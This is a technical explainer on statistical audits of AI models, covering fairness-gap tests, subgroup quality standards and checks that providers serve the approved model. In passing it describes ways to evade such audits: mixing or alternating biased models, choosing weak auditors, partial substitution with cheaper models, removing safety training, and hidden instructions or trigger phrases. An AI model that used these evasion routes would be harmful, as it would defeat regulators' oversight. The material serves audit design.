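Pitsiorlas and colleagues build a tolerance of five points into the hypotheses. Their auditor queries neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using records from the American Community Survey (ACS) in California and from Adult, an older benchmark with the same task. The auditor draws people at random without replacement, makes up to 4,000 queries, and compares men with women. Depending on the run, it receives only the yes-or-no decisions, the scores behind them, or the *logits*, the raw numbers that the network converts into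 scores. These are the average query counts for equal approval rates, where all four models exceed the limit.

| Data and true gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| ACS, 8.9 points | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult, 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult, 17.1 points | 215 | 114 | 75 |

Using logits reduces the number of queries by about two-thirds, but a test that uses scores or logits compares the groups' averages, and the gap in averages can differ from the gap in decisions. Suppose a model gives every man a score of 0.6, and gives half the women 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The average is 0.6 for both groups, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the model approves all the men and only half the women. Decisions alone are enough to test a limit on the gap in decisions, and unlike scores or logits, they cannot mislead the auditor in this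 way.

Richer access did not always help either. For equal opportunity on the ACS data, where both models comply, audits with decisions needed 2,711 and 1,257 queries on average to accept them. Audits with scores needed only 1,060 and 550, but most audits with logits ended undecided. On the Adult data, where the true gaps were 7.5 and 8.2 points, audits with decisions found the violation in only 20% and 30% of runs and ran out of data in the rest.

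The counts in the table also somewhat understate how many queries a verdict takes. A quarter or more of the decision-only audits on the ACS data stopped without a verdict, and the average includes their queries. The test's threshold for rejection, a ratio of 16, is only a working rule. For a nine-point gap and approval rates near 50%, the corrected betting test needs about 2,300 pairs, or 4,600 decisions, even with the best λ. This is probably closer to the number a regulator would need for a verdict that stands up in court.

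The same experiments show why a requirement has to specify which rate it limits. The researchers trained one network on the Adult data to equalise approval rates. Its gap was 0.4 points in approvals but 32 points in equal opportunity, so it would pass an audit of approval rates and badly fail an audit of equal opportunity.

### Choosing the most informative queries

An auditor can also use fewer queries by choosing them well. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train small language models to imitate the audited model's answers so far. They look for the imitations with the largest and smallest gaps between groups, then query the audited model on the inputs where these two disagree most. As answers come in, fewer imitations fit them, and the range of possible gaps narrows.

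The researchers measured the gap between groups in ranking quality instead of approval rates. For comments on news sites, ranking quality is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On a model the researchers had deliberately biased, the method took an average of 144 queries to come within 0.02 of the true gap, while sampling evenly across groups took 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, matched biographies to occupations, the method took 340 queries and even sampling took 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the difference on biographies shrank to 148 queries against 212.

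A regulator could not know to stop at 144 queries. The researchers counted queries until the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, and they could calculate that error only because they knew the true gap. The range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time on the comments but less often on the biographies. Hartmann and colleagues therefore say the range is not guaranteed to contain the true gap when the small model differs in design from the audited one, as it usually will.

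Active selection could probably be combined with a valid betting test. The weighted payout of Chugg and colleagues lets the auditor change the sampling scheme after every answer, as long as every input keeps a known, positive probability of selection. Hartmann and colleagues always take the top-ranked inputs, so all the others have a probability of zero. A regulator would have to draw inputs at random, with higher probabilities for the informative ones, and would lose some of the efficiency gained from active selection. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead proposes dividing the work among several auditors. They query a language model with their own inputs and exchange only summary statistics, which gives them a larger and more representative sample than any of them could collect alone.

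### A test for compliance

In a test for compliance, the null hypothesis is that the gap is outside the limit, either at least +ε or at most −ε. The regulator runs a separate wealth process, starting at 1, against each of these two cases.

- Against "at least +ε", the payout is 1 + λ(ε − D).
- Against "at most −ε", the payout is 1 + λ(ε + D).

Here λ must again be zero or above, and it can be at most 1/(1 − ε) so that the payouts never go negative. The first payout equals what the violation test would pay with a negative λ. That test had to rule out such bets, but this one needs them because they make money when the gap is smaller than ε.

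The regulator approves the model when the smaller of the two wealths reaches 1/α, or 20. Suppose the model does not comply, and its gap is +ε or more. Then ε − D averages zero or less, so the first process is at best a fair game, and Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to 5%. The smaller wealth can never exceed the first, so the chance of a wrong approval is also at most 5%, however large the second grows. If the gap is −ε or less, the same argument applies with the roles reversed. Because approval requires both processes to reach 20, the regulator does not have to split α between them as it does in the test for violation.

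Take a tolerance of five points, a model that approves half of each group, and λ = 0.1. The payouts are as follows.

| Pair of decisions | Against "at least +5 points" | Against "at most −5 points" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first applicant approved | × 0.905 | × 1.105 |
| Same decision for both | × 1.005 | × 1.005 |
| Only the second applicant approved | × 1.105 | × 0.905 |

When the two decisions differ, one process gains about what the other loses, so the product of the two wealths barely changes. Nearly all of the product's growth comes from pairs with the same decision, each of which raises it by 1%. The product must reach at least 400 for both wealths to reach 20, which takes about 600 such pairs, or about 1,200 pairs in total. At that point one process is usually still below 20 because of chance differences between the groups, so approval takes about 2,000 pairs on average.

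A model closer to the limit takes longer to test. The following averages are approximate and assume approval rates near 50% and a λ that suits the true gap.

| True gap | λ | Average pairs until approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.10 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 0.08 | 2,200 |
| 2 points | 0.06 | 3,500 |
| 3 points | 0.04 | 7,500 |
| 4 points | 0.02 | 30,000 |

The hiring tool in New York's example has an observed gap of one point. If that were its true gap, the test would need about 2,200 pairs, but the example has only 1,181 women. With approval rates near 10%, decisions vary less, and the test needs a little over a third as many pairs. The regulator can also finish somewhat sooner if it approves the model once each process has reached 20 at some time, even if they were never both at 20 at the same time. A non-compliant model still has at most a 5% chance of passing, because one of the processes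 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

Under this test, a provider gains a lot from staying well inside the limit. Cutting the gap from four points to two shortens the average audit from 60,000 decisions to 7,000. Under a test for violation, the same provider would have little reason to reduce the gap, since a model with a four-point gap is already presumed compliant.

### Two biased models that pass together

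Suppose a provider has two models. The first approves 70% of men and 30% of women, and the second approves 30% of men and 70% of women. Each has a gap of 40 points, eight times the tolerance, and would fail a reasonable audit on its own. For every application, the provider flips a coin to choose the model. A man's chance of approval is then ½ × 70% + ½ × 30% = 50%, and so is a woman's. The mixture therefore has no gap, and it passes the test for compliance after about 2,000 pairs on average.

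If the regulator records only each applicant's group and the decision, more data would not help, because the mixture has the same evidence distribution as a single model that approves half of each group. The coin does not have to be fair, since any split between about 44% and 56% keeps the gap within five points.

Each decision still comes from a model that the regulator would ban on its own, and the first model might well have approved a woman it turned down if she had been a man. One could argue that this is acceptable, because every applicant faces the same odds before the coin lands and the requirement concerns only those odds. But a regulator that wants to keep such models off the market cannot do it with a limit on the overall gap.

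The loophole exists because the limit has two sides. Mixing two models averages their gaps, so two models that exceed the limit in opposite directions can produce a mixture that meets it. A one-sided rule, such as one requiring that women's approval rate be at most five points below men's, avoids this loophole because the average of two gaps above five points is also above five points. Singh and colleagues prove a general theorem, explained in the section on licences, about which requirements avoid this loophole.

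A provider can do the same thing without a coin by alternating the models from one pair to the next. The gap is then always 40 points in one direction or the other, yet both wealth processes still grow. The proof of the error limit does not cover this case, because it assumes that the model stays the same throughout the test, so that one of the two processes is never a favourable game. The provider could also assign the models by region, favouring men in the north and women in the south. If the regions are equally large, the national gap is zero, and the regulator will find the bias only if it compares men and women within each region.

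## A minimum standard for every large group of users

A regulator could catch the provider that favours men in the north and women in the south, but only if it thought to compare regions. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case with race and gender. A model approves every black man and every white woman, and refuses every black woman and every white man. If the four groups are equally large, it approves half the applicants of each gender and half of each race, so an audit by race alone or by gender alone would find no gap.

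A regulator can set a minimum standard for every group above a certain size, instead of limiting the gap between listed groups. A group's *quality* is its average score, with higher scores for better answers. Every group that makes up at least a share ε of the model's use must have a quality of at least q. Here ε is a share of use and no longer a tolerance. With ε = 5% and q = 85%, the model must answer at least 85% of questions correctly in every group that accounts for at least 5% of all questions. Nobody lists the groups in advance, so the auditor has to search for one that falls below the threshold.

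### Which groups count

Read literally, this rule appears to accept 15% errors but would allow fewer than 1%. Suppose any set of questions counts as a group, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question. If the questions it gets wrong make up 5% of use or more, they form a group with a quality of zero. If they make up less, the worst group consists of all the wrong answers plus enough right ones to reach 5% of use, and its quality is at least 85% only if wrong answers are at most 0.75% of use. Kearns and colleagues raise the same objection to fairness rules that cover every possible group, since any imperfect model is unfair to the people it gets wrong.

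The requirement therefore has to name the attributes that may define a group, such as age, language or topic, even if it doesn't list the groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) explains how the standard can then be expressed as one number. To get it, we calculate the model's quality for each combination of attributes, rank users by that quality, and average over the worst-served 5%. No group of that size or larger defined by these attributes can have lower average quality. Li and colleagues estimate this average from a fixed sample, using one part of the data to learn how errors depend on the attributes and the other to compute the average, with a correction for mistakes in the first step. They also suggest choosing the minimum group size, ε, from the groups in the data. In a dataset on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest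 racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the data, so ε = 5% covers every group at least that large.

Checking every group is harder computationally than statistically. Twenty yes-or-no attributes can define about a million groups. A regulator could bet against each group separately and divide α by the number of groups, a *Bonferroni correction*. The wealth needed for a rejection would then rise from 20 to about 20 million. Because wealth multiplies, reaching that level takes less than six times as many queries to a bad group. But Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a bad group is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of groups, so no fast method is likely to succeed every time. In practice, ordinary machine learning often finds bad groups.

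### Two opposed null hypotheses

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) start from how developers already test their systems. Developers often write only 10 to 50 test cases, choose each one based on earlier results, and stop when they feel they have seen enough. Zhou and colleagues use two null hypotheses to establish what such a search can prove.

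- The *model's null* is that no bad group exists, so every group with a share of at least ε has a quality of at least q.
- The *auditor's null* is that this particular search will find a bad group. More exactly, from some point within a budget of m queries onwards, every group the auditor picks has a quality below q.

The auditor tests the model's null to detect a violation. In each round she picks a group that makes up at least ε of use, draws an input from it at random, and bets that the model will do badly. Suppose the required quality q is 85% and she bets that the group's quality is 60%. A wrong answer multiplies her wealth by 0.40/0.15 ≈ 2.67, and a right one multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 ≈ 0.71. If the model's null is true, the chance of a right answer is at least 85% whichever group she picks, so her bet is never better than fair and the error limit holds. She can choose groups using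 an algorithm, a hunch or a newspaper story, and change her mind after every answer. If she starts with a group whose quality is 60%, she needs about 16 to 22 queries on average.

The auditor has to draw questions at random from a large enough group. If she sends a question she already knows the model gets wrong, the bet is better than fair and the error limit no longer holds. This is a practical problem when no collection of real user inputs exists and she has to write the questions herself or generate them with another model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a failure found this way may belong to a group smaller than ε. A provider could reasonably contest the finding.

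To test the auditor's null, she starts a second wealth process at query m, again with a wealth of 1, and bets on a quality *above* q. If she bets on 95%, a right answer multiplies this wealth by 1.12 and a wrong one divides it by three, so reaching 20 takes at least 27 answers, even if all of them are right. When the wealth reaches 20, she rejects the auditor's null and the model passes this audit. Both tests use the same answers, and the audit ends when either wealth reaches 1/α.

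### Allowing for a slow start

An auditor rarely tests the right group first. Suppose she spends her first 30 queries on groups with a quality of 95%, while still betting on 60%. Her wealth typically falls to about 0.0002. If she then finds a group with a quality of 60%, she needs about 62 more queries to reach a wealth of 20, compared with about 16 if she had started with that group.

Zhou and colleagues borrow a remedy from *changepoint detection*, the branch of statistics concerned with detecting when a process changes. The auditor divides her starting capital into portions and starts betting one more of them at each query. The portions she starts betting early lose most of their value during the search, but those she starts betting around the time she finds the bad group are still intact. With 100 equal portions, she would need roughly 30 to 40 queries after the discovery instead of 62.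 She would also need about that many if she had found the bad group immediately, which is noticeably more than she would need in that case without dividing her capital. The error limit still holds because the portions add up to 1 and she bets each of them in a game that is at best fair.

She also doesn't have to commit to 60%. In the adaptive version, she keeps a list of possible qualities below q, gives more weight to those that would have earned the most so far, and bets on their weighted average. This is close to dividing her capital among many bets, the method recommended in the first section for power one.

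### What the three theorems establish

The two nulls allow three situations.

| | The search settles on a bad group | The search does not |
|---|---|---|
| A bad group exists | only the auditor's null is true | neither null is true |
| No bad group exists | impossible | only the model's null is true |

The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, because a search cannot find a group that doesn't exist. So the combined procedure stays within the error limit α without any correction, as the pair of tests in the first section does.

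Another theorem shows that when the auditor has a budget of m queries, no anytime-valid test can reject her null before query m with probability above α, even if the null is false. She could do as well by ignoring the answers and rejecting at random with probability α. A model can fail an audit at any time, but it cannot reliably pass until the auditor has used her budget. The limit on early rejection follows from comparing two searches that are identical up to query m − 1. From query m on, one picks only bad groups and the other picks only good ones. The test has the same data from both searches before query m, so its probability of rejecting early is the same. The null is true for the first search, so that probability is at most α for both.

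The remaining theorem gives the condition under which passing an audit means that the model complies. A search is *consistent* if, whenever a bad group exists, the quality of the groups it picks eventually settles below q. With a consistent search, the case in which neither null is true disappears as m grows, so the two nulls become exact opposites. The proof needs consistency only to show that the search settles on bad groups if any exist. The converse holds for any search, because settling on a bad group shows that one exists.

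The theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't give a budget at which the risk of missing a bad group falls to any given level, such as 5%. Consistency is an assumption about both the model and the search. Zhou and colleagues note that an auditor can achieve it by sampling at random and fitting a flexible enough predictor of the scores, but how long that takes depends on how well the attributes she records predict where the model fails. A provider trying to hide a weakness would presumably make it hard to predict from those attributes.

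### Two experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions (187 in chemistry, 142 in biology and 119 in physics). They simulated right and wrong answers with probabilities they had chosen, rather than using a real model's answers, so they knew where the weak group was. Accuracy in biology and physics was always at least 85%, the value of q. Accuracy in chemistry depended on the level of the question. It ranged from 25% to 40% in the worst version, from 50% to 75% and from 60% to 77% in two milder ones, and from 92% to 96% in a healthy version. They set ε and α at 5% and m at 40, allowed at most 250 queries, and repeated each setting 100 times.

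The main auditor was a program that was not given the questions' subjects. It converted each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and after every answer it retrained a group of small neural networks to predict which questions the model would fail. If the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted scores fell below q, it sampled from those. Otherwise it sampled from the half that could plausibly turn out worst. The researchers compared it with an auditor that sampled evenly across the known subjects and levels, one that used 30 extra questions to learn where to sample and was not updated after that, and one that was given the weak group from the start.

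The adaptive auditor found the weak group much more often than the two that fixed their plan in advance. It did best when it combined adaptive bets with changepoint detection, which made little difference when the bet was fixed. The auditor that was given the weak group needed as few as 15 to 25 answers, in line with the calculation above. When the model was healthy, no method reported a violation and most audits ended in a pass, though the adaptive auditor took longer because it kept searching for the hardest questions. The healthy version was an easy case, with chemistry well above the threshold, so the proof is better evidence for the error limit than this result. The methods compared similarly with budgets of 10 and 70.

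The second experiment tested a real system that uses a language model to extract social information, such as housing, substance use and family contacts, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model's output matched the experts' annotations in 88% of comparisons, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% by category. With q at 83%, 11 of the 28 categories fell short. The lowest rates were for the high-priority patient flag (58%), patient contacts (68%) and social work consultations (69%). Each category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, which is below the 5% minimum group size. But the two worst categories together make up 7% and average 63%, so the system violates the requirement.

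The auditor could make up to 400 queries, of which the first 20 were random, and the researchers ran each method 40 times. The combination of adaptive bets and changepoint detection again had the most power and needed the fewest annotations, apart from an auditor that knew in advance which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor had only embeddings of the notes and category descriptions, but it sampled weak categories far more often than strong ones (a rank correlation of −0.84 between sampling frequency and accuracy). Embeddings can evidently guide a search, at least when the weakness depends on the topic of the question.

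### How a weak search passes a bad model

In the GPQA experiment, the two auditors with fixed plans often passed models with a serious weakness in chemistry. To see how this can happen, suppose a group makes up 5% of use, and the model correctly answers half of that group's questions and 97% of everyone else's. An auditor who samples all users at random finds that about 95% of the answers are correct. Once she has used up her budget of m queries, the second test needs only about 65 more queries to reach 20, and the model passes.

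This result does not contradict any of the theorems. A bad group exists, the search will not settle on it, and neither null is true, so rejecting the auditor's null is correct. The error limit caps the chance of a pass when the search would have found a bad group, but not the chance that the search misses one. The test of the auditor's null is therefore not a test for compliance in the sense of the first section, and a provider that could choose its own auditor would have an incentive to choose one whose search is likely to miss bad groups.

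The same worry applies to *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed how companies use it and concluded that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Statistics makes it clear that a certificate has to specify the search, the attributes it could use and the budget, but it does not remove this problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger budget where failures would do more harm or the bad groups may be small. They leave open how to measure an auditor's strength. One option is to plant weak groups in a practice system, as they did with GPQA, and count how often the auditor finds them.

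Stronger searches are becoming available. *ProbeLLM* (2026) automatically searches for recurring patterns of failure in language models within a fixed number of probes. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints from users. It runs a sequential test for each group as complaints arrive, corrects for the number of groups, and flags any group whose share of the complaints exceeds its share of the users by a set factor. If a group files 1.75 times its share of complaints, and it files at most 25% more complaints per incident than average, then it suffers at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm (1.75/1.25). On data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method found groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed them. However, the 25% limit is an assumption that complaints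 alone cannot confirm, so for enforcement it is probably safer to query the model directly on any flagged group.

### Many named groups at once

The auditor who sampled evenly across subjects in the GPQA experiment did query the weak group, but she put all the answers into one wealth process, where right answers in biology and physics offset wrong ones in chemistry. If the regulator can name the groups, it can give each one its own wealth process and then combine the processes. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares four ways of doing this for k groups or sites, to test the null hypothesis that the system works as intended in all of them.

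The Bonferroni test rejects when the largest wealth divided by k reaches 1/α. The other three tests use the same threshold for, respectively, the average of the wealths, their product, and the midpoint between the average and the product. Here are the values for ten groups in two invented cases, where the threshold is 20.

| | One group at 250, nine at 0.5 | All ten groups at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest wealth divided by ten | 25 | 0.15 |
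| Average | 25.5 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.5 | 57.7 |
| Midpoint of average and product | 13 | 29.6 |

The product misses a single bad group because the wealths of the nine healthy groups shrink it. It does reject when every group is slightly bad, because it combines evidence that is too weak in any one group. The midpoint, which Bharti and colleagues call the balanced test, works in both cases. With one bad group, it only has to wait until that group's wealth has grown from 250 to about 400, which takes a few more answers.

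Bharti and colleagues prove bounds on the expected waiting time. When one group is bad, the bounds for the Bonferroni, average and balanced tests grow only with the logarithm of k, while the bound for the product grows roughly in proportion to k ln k. When all groups are bad, the part of the bound that depends on α shrinks in proportion to 1/k for the product and the balanced test. Bharti and colleagues stress this gain in their summary, but the full bound also has a part that doesn't shrink as groups are added, because the bettor in each group still has to learn how much to stake. The product also requires independent results, so it is unsuitable for overlapping groups that share answers.

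The researchers simulated 250 streams of data with α = 1%, running each setting 1,000 times. The bad streams had an average deviation of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. When about 1% of the streams were bad, the product test had still not rejected after 1,000 steps, while the other three tests rejected much earlier, at similar times. At 30%, all four took about 140 to 200 steps. At 75%, the product test and the balanced test needed at most about 50 steps, clearly fewer than the other two.

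They also tested ConceptCLIP, a model that diagnoses medical images, on ten groups, including brain scans, mammograms and chest X-rays. They required its predicted probability of disease to be right on average in every group. It was off by at least five percentage points in eight groups, and the product and balanced tests detected this fastest. Predictions were 31 points too high for brain CT scans and 30 points too low for CT scans of Covid patients. Errors in opposite directions nearly cancel, leaving an average of half a point over the ten groups, so a test on pooled data could easily have missed them. When the researchers corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopies, the Bonferroni and average tests became the fastest, and the balanced test was nearly as fast.

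Each step in these experiments uses one result from every group, so 50 steps with 250 groups require 12,500 results. That is fine for a hospital that collects them anyway but expensive for a regulator that pays for each query. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, study the case where the tester can query only one group at a time. They prove that any rule for choosing the next group keeps the error limit, as long as the choice depends only on earlier results. Their own rule favours the group in which wealth could plausibly grow fastest, given the data so far. In the long run, wealth under this rule grows as fast as it would for a bettor who knew from the start which group was best to query and how much to bet on it.

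A rejection by the average, product or balanced test shows that at least one group falls below the minimum standard, but it does not prove which one. To order a repair for a specific group, the regulator needs that group's own wealth to reach k/α. The Bonferroni test is therefore still useful, even though the average test never rejects later than it does (the average wealth is always at least the largest wealth divided by k).

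With named groups, the regulator can also test for compliance. It bets in each group that quality is above q and approves the model once its wealth in every group has reached 20. As in the test for compliance with a limit on the gap, requiring every group to reach 20 keeps the chance of a wrong approval at 5% or less, however many groups there are. For q = 85% and a true quality of 95% in every group, this takes about 59 queries per group, or roughly 600 for ten groups. A provider could still mix two models that fail different groups, a problem discussed in the section on licences.

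## A duty to serve the model that was approved

A provider can pass any of the tests described so far and then serve its customers a different model. A cheaper one saves money, and customers can rarely tell from a single answer. The best evidence that this happens comes from resellers, often called relays or gateways, which sell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 24 of their *endpoints*, the addresses at which a service accepts queries. About 46% failed a check of the model's identity, and one endpoint sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, according to Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*

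In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with the developers' own services. On factual questions, they found differences at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and at two of the ten that did not. They stress that a difference does not prove a breach, because a relay may have disclosed that it adds instructions or sometimes uses a fallback model.

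The requirement is that the deployed model's answers to prompts from a named population follow the same probability distribution as those of a *reference copy*, a preserved version of the approved model. The auditor can't just check whether two answers match, because language models choose their words partly at random. Even when Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched off this randomness for 100 prompts in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. A workable requirement therefore has to allow some distance between the two distributions.

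### Who could hold the reference copy

If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a reference copy. For a closed model, the regulator could require the provider to deposit a copy when it applies for approval, but would then have to protect that copy from theft. Wu and colleagues used the developer's official service as the reference. That works for checking a reseller but not the developer, which could change the reference and the service being tested at the same time.

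The regulator could also record the approved model's answers and compare later answers with them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does something similar for 131 commercial endpoints at 34 providers. It looks for prompts on which two or more *tokens* (words or pieces of words) are tied as the most likely start of the answer. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so the method needs only one token per query and costs a thirtieth as much as the best alternatives that also use only text. It shows that something has changed since the record began, but not whether the provider was serving the right model at that point.

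### Betting that behaviour has changed

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test for a regulator that has certified a model and can later access it only through the provider's interface.

1. The auditor sends the same prompt to the reference copy and the deployed model.
2. A scoring program rates one behaviour, such as toxicity, in both answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the reference copy's score b and the deployed model's score b′.
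3. A small neural network φ (phi), trained only on earlier scores, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. It learns to give high numbers to scores typical of the reference copy and low numbers to scores typical of the deployed model.
4. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
5. If her wealth has reached 1/α, the auditor reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new pair of scores, and the auditor sends another prompt.

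The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the permitted kind could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The bet is therefore at best fair, and Ville's inequality gives the error limit.

For a yes-or-no score, the numerator is the payout 1 + λD from the section on group gaps, with the two models in place of the two groups. Suppose 5% of the reference copy's answers are harmful and 10% of the deployed model's are, independently of each other. With no tolerance, the best λ is about 0.36, and the logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.0091 per prompt. The auditor needs about 330 prompts to reach a wealth of 20.

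This formula subtracts the tolerance ε from the logarithm of wealth at each prompt, so with ε = 0.01 wealth shrinks in the long run, even though the distance between the models is nearly 0.05. Richter and colleagues prove that the test has power one if the network learns to add more than ε per prompt to this logarithm before the subtraction, but no network can do that here. Chugg and colleagues use the payout 1 + λ(D − ε), which avoids the problem. With the same tolerance, their test would need about 510 prompts.

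This is a test for violation, so passing it does not show that the deployed model matches the reference copy. To show that the two models have close rates of one yes-or-no behaviour, the regulator can use the compliance test from the section on group gaps, again with models in place of groups. The query counts given there still apply. No test can prove exact equality, because a finite sample cannot rule out a very small difference.

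In experiments from 2024, Richter and colleagues used further training to remove the safety training from three small open models, including Llama3-8B. They saved ten altered versions of each model and tested them with zero tolerance for differences in toxicity from the original. For Llama3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

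They also trained Llama3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, which made it more toxic. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance that changing only the sampling settings produces, and the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. In a translation experiment, the test distinguished Llama3 from a better translator, Aya-23-8B, after 100 prompts in nearly every run.

The test covers only the behaviour it scores, so a substitute model that is equally toxic but worse at arithmetic passes a toxicity test. The test is also not designed to find changes that appear only on a few rare prompts, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase.

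### What an auditor can learn from text alone

Cai and colleagues asked whether an auditor can detect any substitution, not only one that changes a chosen behaviour. One common way to cut costs is *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 16. The researchers trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. The classifiers could tell the original from the 8-bit version only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier work had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time. Benchmark scores were also weak evidence of substitution. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version 77.8%.

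They also tried a statistical test based on the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which checks whether two answers from the same source agree at more token positions than two answers from different sources. With repeated answers to 25 prompts, the test had some success detecting a fully quantised version of a larger model. But when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than for an honest provider.

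Some interfaces also return the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. Cai and colleagues found these more informative than text, but the probabilities vary with hardware and software, and a provider can stop publishing them. The strongest option they discuss is a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip that can certify which model it is running. In their measurement, it reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. But it requires the provider's cooperation, and the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

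*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each of the deployed model's answers by comparing it with many answers from a local reference copy. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the deployed model, once each, and runs each prompt 100 times on the local copy. For each prompt, the local copy then scores all 101 answers by how far down its list of likely next tokens each token was. If the two models are the same, the deployed model's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of these scores. The auditor checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly, using a standard fixed-sample test (Cramér–von Mises).

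Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's detection rate over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. The average was 86% to 90% for a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules and 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions. For 8-bit versions of two of the three models, it was about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. The test also detected full replacement by another model, and it detected further training within the first pass through the data. Running the test requires the weights, so only the developer or a regulator with a deposited copy could use it on a closed model.

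### When only some queries go to a cheaper model

A provider that sends a share r of its queries to a cheaper model is much harder to catch than one that sends them all. If P is the distribution of the approved model's answers and R that of the substitute's, customers receive answers from the mixture (1 − r)P + rR. The mixture differs from P by r(R − P), so any gap in average scores is also multiplied by r. For small gaps, the logarithm of wealth grows per query in proportion to the square of the gap. The number of queries needed to detect substitution therefore rises roughly as 1/r², and 10% substitution takes about 100 times as many queries to detect as full substitution.

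Suppose the approved model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and the substitute answers 60%. The auditor knows the 80% figure from the reference copy and bets on the correct alternative, 60%, with α = 0.05.

| Share of queries sent to the substitute | Correct answers | Approximate queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 29 |
| 50% | 70% | 106 |
| 20% | 76% | 630 |
| 10% | 78% | 2,450 |

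Here, detecting 10% substitution requires about 86 times as many queries as detecting full substitution. The ratio approaches 100 when the models are closer in quality, but then every row requires more queries. At 10% substitution, the provider keeps only a tenth of the saving it would get from full substitution.

The square law does not apply if a single answer can reveal the substitute. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are of a kind that the approved model practically never produces. With full substitution, the auditor needs five queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. With 10% substitution, one answer in 20 is of this kind, and she needs 59 queries, about 12 times as many. The number of queries therefore grows roughly as 1/r.

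Zhang and colleagues found this faster pattern for many commercial models. They asked each model for short strings of random digits, which language models produce with characteristic biases. When two models had clearly different biases, they could detect substitution of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% with roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries. Halving the share doubled the number of queries instead of quadrupling it. These figures describe how well the answers separate honest services from diluted ones. When they fixed a threshold in advance to control false alarms, the number of queries followed the square law again.

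They also ran a betting version on small models. With 30% substitution, it stopped after an average of about 28 queries for one substitute and 68 for another. With full substitution, it took 8 and 17. Reducing substitution to 30% therefore raised the number of queries about fourfold, whereas the square law predicts a factor of 11.

The square law remains the safer assumption for a regulator, because the most tempting substitutes are closely related to the approved model, such as an older release or a quantised version. Zhang and colleagues' test could not reliably tell apart 54 of the 272 model pairs they tried. Some of these pairs were closely related models, and in others the approved model's answers had no distinctive pattern.

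### Honest providers also differ

A more sensitive test also detects more differences unrelated to cheating. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that serve the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They perfectly separated two companies that both advertised 8-bit precision for the model Mistral Nemo. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that the software used to run a model can change its answers enough to alter benchmark rankings. The cause may be trivial. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the MMD test flagged one company's Mistral service in every trial because its answers lacked a leading space.

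Providers also choose settings. The *temperature* controls how random the choice of words is, penalties discourage repetition, and many services add a default instruction to each prompt. The null hypothesis "this provider serves the approved model" therefore covers a set of distributions, one for each legitimate way of running the model. To stay within the error limit, a test must rarely raise an alarm under each of these distributions, which in a betting test means the payout must average at most 1 under each.

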